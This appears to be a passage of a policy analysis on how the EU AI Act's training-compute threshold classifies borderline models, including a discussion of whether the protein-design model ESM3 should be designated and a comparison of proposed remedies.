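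Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If K2.5's estimated 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP is the other 15%, the total is 3.9 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Cursor may have measured the share in chip-hours, which would overstate the FLOP used for reinforcement learning. But even if utilisation was 5% for Cursor's work and 35% for Moonshot's, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. Cursor therefore probably turned a model below the threshold into one above it. It also seems to have added enough compute to count as the provider under the one-third test.

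The evidence on frontier developers is less direct. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, say the laboratories are intent on scaling reinforcement learning and credit it with major gains. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated tasks for training models, though this spending doesn't measure compute. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, and that the improvement came from post-training.

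In late 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The measure tracks the quality of pre-training, not how compute was divided between pre-training and post-training, and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

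Experiments on small models give conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning's share of training compute should keep rising as the budget grows. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls. It isn't safe to assume that either result holds for models thousands of times larger.

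### Compute spent on answering

The compute a model uses to answer users doesn't count as training compute, because it leaves the parameters unchanged and Recital 111 refers to methods that enhance a model before deployment. A 20,000-token answer from gpt-oss-120b takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP by the short formula, so 49 billion such answers would use about 10^25 FLOP without affecting the model's classification. It is less clear whether this compute counts if a provider later trains the model on those answers. Read literally, the rule on private synthetic data would then cover the compute used to generate them.

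Users of the gpt-oss models can choose between three levels of reasoning effort. A higher level makes the model write more before it answers.

| Test without tools (score in %) | gpt-oss-120b, low | gpt-oss-120b, medium | gpt-oss-120b, high | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2 | 8.6 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
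| MMLU (academic subjects) | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 85.3 |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b with slightly more than a tenth of the chip-hours it used for gpt-oss-120b. At high reasoning effort, the smaller model beat the larger one's medium setting by nearly 12 points on AIME, but scored below its low setting on MMLU. Extra reasoning seems to compensate for less training much better on mathematics than on tests of knowledge. Extra reasoning also has limits within a subject. When Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each question in a biology test many times and took the most common answer, its score did not improve.

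The larger model led at every equal level of effort on these four tests, which a defender of the threshold could cite as evidence that training compute still helps to rank models. But the threshold is fixed, and longer reasoning lets models below it reach results that once required more training. Providers or users can also raise the effort after release without changing the training total. If the Commission relied on benchmark scores to designate a model, it would have to choose an effort setting, and gpt-oss-120b's score on AIME ranges from 50 to over 92 depending on that setting.

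## ESM3: a biology model below the threshold proposed for designation

ESM3 is a generative model that designs proteins. The American company EvolutionaryScale announced it in June 2024 and trained the largest version with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the AI Act's stricter tier should cover ESM3, because the model might help someone develop a biological weapon, but concludes that the tier currently does not. One of the four remedies the paper proposes is for the Commission to designate the model.

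To designate ESM3, the Commission would have to treat it as a general-purpose model, although it doesn't produce ordinary language. The Commission would also have to find, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how ESM3 handles sequence, structure and function together. Each amino acid gets one token for its identity and another, chosen from 4,096 possibilities, for the shape of the chain around it. Keywords describe the protein's function. During training, the developers hid a random share of the tokens and the model learned to predict them. To design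 a protein, a user supplies whatever is already fixed, such as part of a sequence or a keyword, and the model fills in the rest.

EvolutionaryScale used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, of the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. The model generated tens of thousands of candidates, and the researchers tested 88 of them in the laboratory to find out which worked. One was unlike any known fluorescent protein but about fifty times dimmer than natural ones. A second round of design and testing produced a bright protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with its nearest known relative.

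| ESM3 version | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 80 to 320 billion | 6.7 × 10^20 to 2.7 × 10^21 |
| 7.7 billion parameters | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| 98.5 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 |

The architecture-based formula confirms the largest figure: 6 × (9.85 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^12) = 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach the threshold, that version would have needed about 17 trillion tokens, more than nine times as many as it was trained on.

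Qureshi and colleagues analyse the smallest version of ESM3 because anyone can download it, but they mistakenly give its compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure is at least 400 times lower. Only the largest version exceeds the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission normally requires for a model to count as general-purpose.

### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

The proposal's best support is Recital 98 of the Act, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". Self-supervision means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts, as ESM3 does. Read literally, the recital covers even the smallest ESM3. But it would also cover a large weather model trained the same way, and Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its typical examples.

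The largest ESM3 model meets the compute criterion in the Commission's indicative test for general-purpose models, but it seems to fail the output criterion because it generates proteins rather than language, images or video. In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, Hopkins (2025), a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues that it could meet both. She points out that the test does not specify human language, and that ESM3 processes and generates protein sequences much as a chatbot processes and generates English.

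This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The European Commission counts computer code as text and speech as audio but mentions no biological equivalent. It chose language because models use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and although protein sequences may store knowledge, people don't use them to communicate.

Qureshi and colleagues also think the guidelines mean human language, and they add that ESM3 receives none. That is slightly too strong, because ESM3 takes function keywords as input and can predict them, and these are English biological terms. But the keywords come from a fixed list of about 68,000, so the model can't use them to hold a conversation.

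Hopkins's alternative argument is more promising. Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model that fails the indicative test is still general-purpose if it "exceptionally" displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as "not an absolute rule". In earlier answers, the Commission accepted that a model could be general within a single modality, such as text or images, "if the modality is flexible enough".

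ESM3 can complete a partial sequence, predict a protein's shape, propose a sequence for a given shape and label a protein's function. These could count as several distinct tasks or as variations on one. Under the guidelines, an image generator may be general-purpose because its flexible output serves many uses. A supporter of designation could make the same argument for a model whose proteins might become medicines or laboratory tools.

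However, the Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically for modelling "weather patterns or physical systems", and place it out of scope if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The largest ESM3 used almost exactly that much compute. The condition about narrow tasks is open to argument, but the example suggests that the Commission expected scientific models to fall outside the rules. If the Commission designated ESM3 anyway, the provider could quote the guidelines against it in court.

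### Equivalence to the most advanced models

Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. This suggests that lawmakers had biology in mind when they wrote the criteria. The example doesn't show that they wanted to designate specialised biology models, because a general chatbot can also process protein or DNA sequences.

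ESM3 does less well on other criteria listed on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, such as training data size, autonomy and access to tools. It was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, about a ninth as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and it doesn't pursue tasks on its own or choose tools.

ESM3 is more likely to be a tool that another model uses. RAND, an American research institute, chose it as one of two biological tools for case studies of how language-model agents work with such software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testers would miss by examining either alone. That concern could justify designating the agent's underlying model, which is more clearly general-purpose.

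ESM3 can't write an essay, program a computer or plan a project, so its capabilities can match those of the most advanced models only if the Commission compares it with other biology models. In June 2024, ESM3 would have done well in that comparison. In its *ESM3* announcement, EvolutionaryScale said it believed that no developer had trained a biological model with more compute. The largest version also predicted protein structures more accurately than the earlier model ESMFold, scoring 0.895 against 0.865 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

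As with DeepSeek's R1, newer models had by 2026 made it harder to argue that ESM3 was among the most advanced. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that the non-profit Biohub, started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, recruited EvolutionaryScale's team. In May, Biohub (2026) released new protein models, including ESMC and ESMFold2. Scientific American reports Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's leading system for predicting protein structures.

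The Commission could instead base its decision on ESM3's impact, which it need not measure against that of other models. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, and Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, production and weaponisation.

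Those ratings are subjective. The researchers based them on ESM3's documentation rather than on experiments, and they acknowledge that an attacker would still face significant obstacles in obtaining materials, gaining access to a laboratory and avoiding detection. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to add much real-world risk, and other specialists who think it highly likely that AI will help attackers significantly. The fact that ESM3 could plausibly benefit an attacker is a good reason to test it, but weak evidence that its impact equals that of the leading general-purpose models.

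### How EvolutionaryScale limited the open version

EvolutionaryScale released the weights of ESM3-open, a version with 1.4 billion parameters. Before training it, the company removed 10.6 million sequences that resembled proteins from viruses or from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also removed 14% of the function keywords so that users could not prompt the model with terms related to viruses and toxins.

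Hayes and colleagues then compared ESM3-open with a model trained on unfiltered data with the same compute. One test measured the correlation between each model's predictions of mutation effects and laboratory results (a perfect correlation is 1).

| Test | Unfiltered model | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
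| Accuracy of predicted structures, viral proteins | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The filtering reduced the model's ability to predict viral mutations but had little effect on its predictions for other proteins. On viral mutations, ESM3-open performed well below EVMutation, a statistical method that doesn't use deep learning, and about as well as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another. Its predictions of viral structures became only slightly worse.

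EvolutionaryScale gave outside scientists access to the model and a technical report on its risks. According to the company, the scientists agreed unanimously that the benefits of release greatly outweighed any potential risks. But these tests cover only the model as released, and further training on viral data might restore some of the capability that filtering removed. OpenAI tested a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b because of a similar concern, but Hayes and colleagues report no similar test.

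Independent ratings of biological tools don't establish how dangerous ESM3 is. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that rated 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its highest-concern category. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a paper from a research hackathon, notes that the index doesn't name the tools, so outsiders can't look up a rating for ESM3.

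The case for designation therefore draws on two different models. Anyone can run ESM3-open without supervision, but its training used far less than 10^23 FLOP and its developer filtered the training data. The largest version used more than 10^24 FLOP, but Qureshi and colleagues report that users can reach it only through EvolutionaryScale's online service, which has safety filters.

### Whether biology models need their own rule

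Critics of designation can accept that ESM3 is dangerous but argue that a specialised tool needs a rule about biology rather than a broader definition of "general-purpose". Even some researchers who want more oversight describe such tools in ways that support this objection. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call them "narrow but highly capable". Hopkins, in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*, urges policymakers to account for the differences between biological models and language models. Some duties for general-purpose models, such as having a copyright policy, would do nothing to prevent a biological attack. A broader definition could also cover harmless scientific models whose developers had relied on the guidelines.

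The United States briefly had the kind of rule these critics favour. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models in general but only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower threshold applied whether or not a model was general-purpose or produced language. The largest ESM3 would have crossed it after about 170 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through its training. In the EU, crossing 10^23 FLOP triggers no special duties for biology models.

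The American threshold would still have missed ESM3-open, the version without access controls. Lowering the threshold might not fix the problem, because GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* considers it an open question how much compute matters for such tools' capabilities. President Trump revoked the order that set the threshold in January 2025, and the *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* found that no equivalent for biosecurity had replaced it.

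Supporters of designation can reply that better rules mostly don't exist yet. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the EU's export controls on dual-use goods don't list biological AI models, and listing them would not prevent misuse inside the EU. They say the proposed European Biotech Act is at an early stage. In the United States, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked Congress for standards for evaluating biological models, oversight of dangerous research done on computers, and a process for restricting access to sensitive datasets. Designation would use a power the Commission already has, and the Center says it need not burden academic work because the AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

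The lack of other rules is a good reason to act on biology models in general, but designating ESM3 would achieve little. The open weights have been public since 2024, and the largest version is already behind access controls. It is unclear who would have to comply. EvolutionaryScale's team has moved to Biohub, whose code repository now includes the instructions for using ESM3. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge, and a non-profit could argue that giving a model to researchers isn't commercial.

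Qureshi and colleagues call designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer to combine it with new guidelines. In these, the Commission could drop the language requirement or recognise as general-purpose any model that performs a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. Neither change would need new legislation, and either could also cover ESM3's successors. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take much longer, but the Commission would no longer have to argue that proteins are a language.

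## Proposals for borderline models: move the threshold, change the counting or designate by capability

The request by Qureshi and colleagues to designate ESM3 is one of several proposals for models that the 10^25 FLOP threshold classifies poorly. Most would need no new legislation, because the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, add other tests of capability and designate individual models.

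| Remedy | Who decides | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the threshold | Commission | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Add benchmarks or other indicators | Commission | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Change what counts as training compute | Commission | New guidelines |
| Designate one model | Commission, alone or after an alert from the scientific panel | Decision under Article 51(1)(b) |
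| Regulate developers instead of models | European Parliament and Council | Amendment of the Act |

A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission amends details of an existing law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that period by three more.

### Moving the threshold

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, consider two purposes for the threshold. One is to identify the first models to reach a new scale, so that regulators learn what is coming. This would require raising the threshold over time, because the largest training runs keep growing. The other is to cover every model with a given level of ability, which would require lowering it as the compute needed for that ability falls.

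These aims already produce very different thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. A threshold that had grown at that rate since the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have reached 10^25 × 4^(28/12), or 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, by December 2026. Moonshot's efficiency claims for Kimi K3 imply that the compute needed for a given result halves about every nine months. A threshold that had fallen at that rate over the same period would have reached 10^25 ÷ 2^(28/9), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both rates are rough, but the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 200, so better measurements are unlikely to reconcile them.

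Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that regulators can properly evaluate only a limited number. They suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also suggest tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its compute. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below the threshold as soon as someone trained a model with more than 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. But each adjustment would presumably need its own delegated act, and because the period for objections can last up to six months, the next review could begin before the last change took effect.

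Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The French developer Mistral would benefit, since outside estimates put several of its large models between 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi adds that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest their classification under Article 52(2), though the Act provides for them to succeed only "exceptionally".

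Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exempt Llama 3.1 405B from the stricter tier, as intended, but it would probably exempt Kimi K3 too, unless the Commission designated it. K3, which anyone can download, likely took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and in July 2026 it scored within a few points of the best closed models on several tests.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would bring in DeepSeek-V3, along with weaker models such as Llama 3.1 70B. It would still miss DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is much stronger than V3 but took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler describe covering models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as very cautious by the standards of 2024. Doing so gives a wide margin of safety but carries the greatest risk of burdening companies whose models later turn out to be harmless. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but point out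 that cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it lets smaller companies reach any fixed threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds only to select models that deserve a closer look. They consider compute a crude proxy for a model's capabilities and a cruder one for its risks, so they argue that it should not determine which safety measures a company must ultimately take. A company whose model was selected would notify the regulator and test the model, and its further obligations would depend on the results. It could take precautions during testing and drop them if they proved unnecessary.

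Heim and Koessler prefer compute as a first filter, even though other measures track risk better, because a first filter has to work early and cheaply. Nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. They suggest later adding capability tests to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used ones.

This defence handles over-inclusion well but under-inclusion less well. If Pangu Ultra is harmless, testing will show it, and the burden of including it is modest. But models that the filter misses never reach the testing stage, so a regulator who accepted the argument would want a fairly low threshold with light initial duties. The AI Act has a higher threshold and imposes duties from the start to mitigate risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler hoped that the codes of practice would soften this by linking the required measures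 to test results.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) for the think tank CERRE, objects that the compute thresholds break with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a product does, whatever technique its maker used. They argue that the thresholds reduce a question about a model's qualities to a single technical number. Companies and regulators then spend their effort working out whether a model exceeds the number, and some companies may try to game it.

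The borderline cases support this complaint, because a model's classification can depend on details of counting and training that don't indicate how dangerous it is. V4-Pro's classification can depend on whether DeepSeek counts the comparisons between neighbouring tokens. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick probably stays below the threshold, but a developer that ran a finished teacher model separately over all the training data would have to report 1.49 × 10^25 FLOP for an identical model.

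Meyers and colleagues also point out that a provider whose model stays below the threshold has no duty under the Act to monitor the model after release or to report serious incidents, even if people die when someone uses a system built on it. The system's provider may have to report such incidents, but it often knows less about the model than the model's provider does.

Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project or gave input, and both have a commercial interest in how the EU classifies models, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper. The paper recommends only that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute thresholds in light of current technology. Meyers and colleagues prefer to ask what a model can do, but Heim and Koessler's main point still stands against the recommendation, because that question can't be answered reliably before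 training.

### Changing what counts

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known relationship between compute and performance comes from pre-training, and that companies fine-tune a model too often to remeasure it each time. They also thought leaving out fine-tuning would matter little, because it usually took around 1% of the compute used for pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model.

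That last reason was sound in 2024 but is weaker now. Counting only pre-training could lower the estimate for Cursor's Composer 2.5 from about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to near the 5.9 × 10^24 of its base model, Kimi K2.5. The rule would not settle V4-Pro's classification, because the dispute over that model starts with how to count pre-training. Recital 111 lists fine-tuning and synthetic data among the activities to count, so the Commission would struggle to justify leaving them out.

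Other proposals would raise or lower the compute count. The anonymous submission to the Commission's 2025 consultation proposed excluding synthetic data, which would keep more models below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for the compute that a developer saves by reusing an existing model, which could put Llama 4 Scout and Maverick above the threshold.

Erben and colleagues focus on checking the compute figures that providers report. They would require every provider to submit both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, so that the regulator could look into large differences. The regulator would also investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. That rule would have drawn attention to DeepSeek-V3, although its published inputs are plausible and its total is well below the threshold. The check would often find efficient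 models rather than false reports, but it could still be useful because the Commission might want to designate those models.

The Commission could adopt new guidelines quickly, but they would not bind providers or courts. Under Article 53(5), it could instead set binding methods for calculating the compute figures in a provider's technical documentation.

### Testing models against a reference

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how the Commission could classify models by benchmark scores. Its example uses more than 30 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and the hardest level of MATH.

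Hobbhahn and colleagues first rescale the scores so that each test has the same spread. They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variation between models. They interpret this sum as general capability because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. GPQA Diamond gets the largest weight, 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro at 2.60, the hardest MATH problems at 2.30 and HumanEval at 1.98. To score a model, the regulator writes each test result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25.

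The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which gives a minimum score of 0.99. To save effort, they drop weak models early, first those below 65% on MMLU-Pro, then those below 40% on GPQA Diamond or 45% on MATH level 5.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and 82.6% on a version of HumanEval that covers several programming languages. These results give it a score of 0.29 before the mathematics test is added. It would need 30% on MATH level 5, the hardest, to reach GPT-4o's level, and 45% to avoid being dropped early. V3 scored 90.2% on a selection of MATH problems from all levels, so it would almost certainly qualify. The scores Meta published for Llama 3.1 70B give it −0.40, so it would need 61% on level 5. It averaged 68% across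 all levels, so it would probably fall short.

The method would therefore include V3 and exclude Llama 3.1 70B. No compute threshold can do that, because Llama 3.1 70B took almost twice as much compute to train. The table compares this approach with two other thresholds. The last column is a judgement based on published scores, because developers haven't run all four tests under the same conditions.

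| Model (estimated FLOP) | 10^25, as now | 10^26 | 3 × 10^24 | Benchmarks, GPT-4o as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | In | Out | In | Probably in |
| Kimi K3 (perhaps 2.1 × 10^25) | Probably in | Probably out | In | In |
| Pangu Ultra (1.07 × 10^25) | In | Out | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (about 10^25) | Disputed | Out | In | In |
| Llama 3.1 70B (6.3 × 10^24) | Out | Out | In | Probably out |
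| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | Out | Out | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2.5 × 10^24) | Out | Out | Probably out | In |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2.2 to 8.6 × 10^24) | Out | Out | Depends on the count | In |
| gpt-oss-120b (1.1 to 3.0 × 10^24) | Out | Out | Probably out | In |
| ESM3, largest version (1.07 × 10^24) | Out | Out | Out | Out |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and by late 2026 a capability threshold set at its level would cover many ordinary models. Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 92% and 95% on GPQA Diamond, so that test now barely distinguishes the leading models. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months.

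A provider might also make its model score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and would count the regulator's result if it was better than the provider's using the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them. The instructions would have to fix how long a model may reason, because scores such as gpt-oss-120b's depend heavily on that setting.

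Unlike compute estimates, benchmark scores are not available before training, so they cannot trigger a notification at that stage. They could supplement the threshold but not replace it as an early warning.

### Designating individual models

Designation lets the Commission classify a single model as having systemic risk without changing the rules for others. V4-Flash is a natural candidate because of its capabilities, and so is any later model that gets similar results from little compute. Erben and colleagues cite this power as a reason why the threshold doesn't need to be perfect, but their reasoning holds only if the Commission uses the power.

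The Commission can also consider how widely people use a model. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this, because some harms, such as those from biased answers, become systemic only when a model has many users. Annex XIII already presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users there. Counting registered users suits a popular online service but works poorly for downloaded weights, whose users don't have to register with anyone.

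Testing capacity is a practical limit on designating models by capability. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the unit that evaluates models just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already had 33 models above the threshold, and a search for capable models below it would add many more. The unit has outside help from a new scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel's alerts can lead to a designation.

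A designated provider could also challenge the decision in court. It could deny that its model matches the most advanced ones, or argue, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) does, that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the stricter tier but not sufficient. On that reading, a high benchmark score would not be enough, because the model must also present a systemic risk as the Act defines it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this legal question open. Published benchmarks would still strengthen the Commission's position by making it harder for a provider to call the decision arbitrary.

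Delay favours the provider. If a designation takes a year to prepare and longer to defend, competitors may have long overtaken the model by then, as they did DeepSeek's R1.

### Regulating the developer

Lawmakers could instead attach the duties to large AI companies, defined by revenue or by spending on research or computing. Such a rule would cover OpenAI's small reasoning models and Llama 4 Maverick without anyone counting their FLOP. It could also cover a teacher model that a company trains and never releases, such as Behemoth. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model, and it could burden a large one whose models are all harmless.

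Some American states combine a company-size test with a compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company has to meet both conditions, so the revenue test narrows the law and doesn't extend it to large companies' small models.

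The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute to train such models. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, which the EU's threshold can miss. That version would still not have covered Maverick, because Behemoth's estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is below the 10^26 threshold for frontier models. Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's.

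In the EU, a rule based on the developer would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. The amendment they adopted in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission must by law update the threshold when necessary, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, but the Act sets no date. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September, and that it preferred to make the change through a delegated act rather than the wider reform of EU digital rules. In October the Joint Research Centre (2025) published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models, including studies on compute, benchmarks and reach. They are advice to the Commission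 and do not state its position.

The internal list of 2026 priorities that LexisNexis described included a review of the threshold but set aside systemic-risk criteria. This suggests that the Commission was more willing to change the threshold than to build a system of benchmarks. In April 2026 Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, and it does not appear to have announced a decision by December 2026.

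The AI Office's first formal requests for information may show how it classifies models in practice. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about the stricter tier's duties. The AI Office must therefore have had at least a working view of which providers those were, whether from their notifications or from its own estimates.

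That view is not public. Mondaq reports that the Commission has not named the companies that received questions about safety. According to the news site Arab48 (2026), Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests, but it is not known whether DeepSeek or Moonshot had to answer questions about systemic risk. Either way, a question to a company is not a legal finding about its model.

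The requests could help settle borderline cases, because the Commission can demand documents and fine a provider for misleading answers. Providers must normally document how much compute they used, even for models below the threshold, but open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. If V4-Pro's licence qualifies, DeepSeek could say it did not have to prepare the documents that would show whether the exemption applies.

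Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Mondaq's account of the first enforcement steps doesn't mention a list, a designation or a successful challenge to a classification, but this is weak evidence that there have been none, since the article is mainly about the requests for information. Until a model appears on the list, outsiders may not know whether its provider has notified the Commission, contested the classification or done neither.
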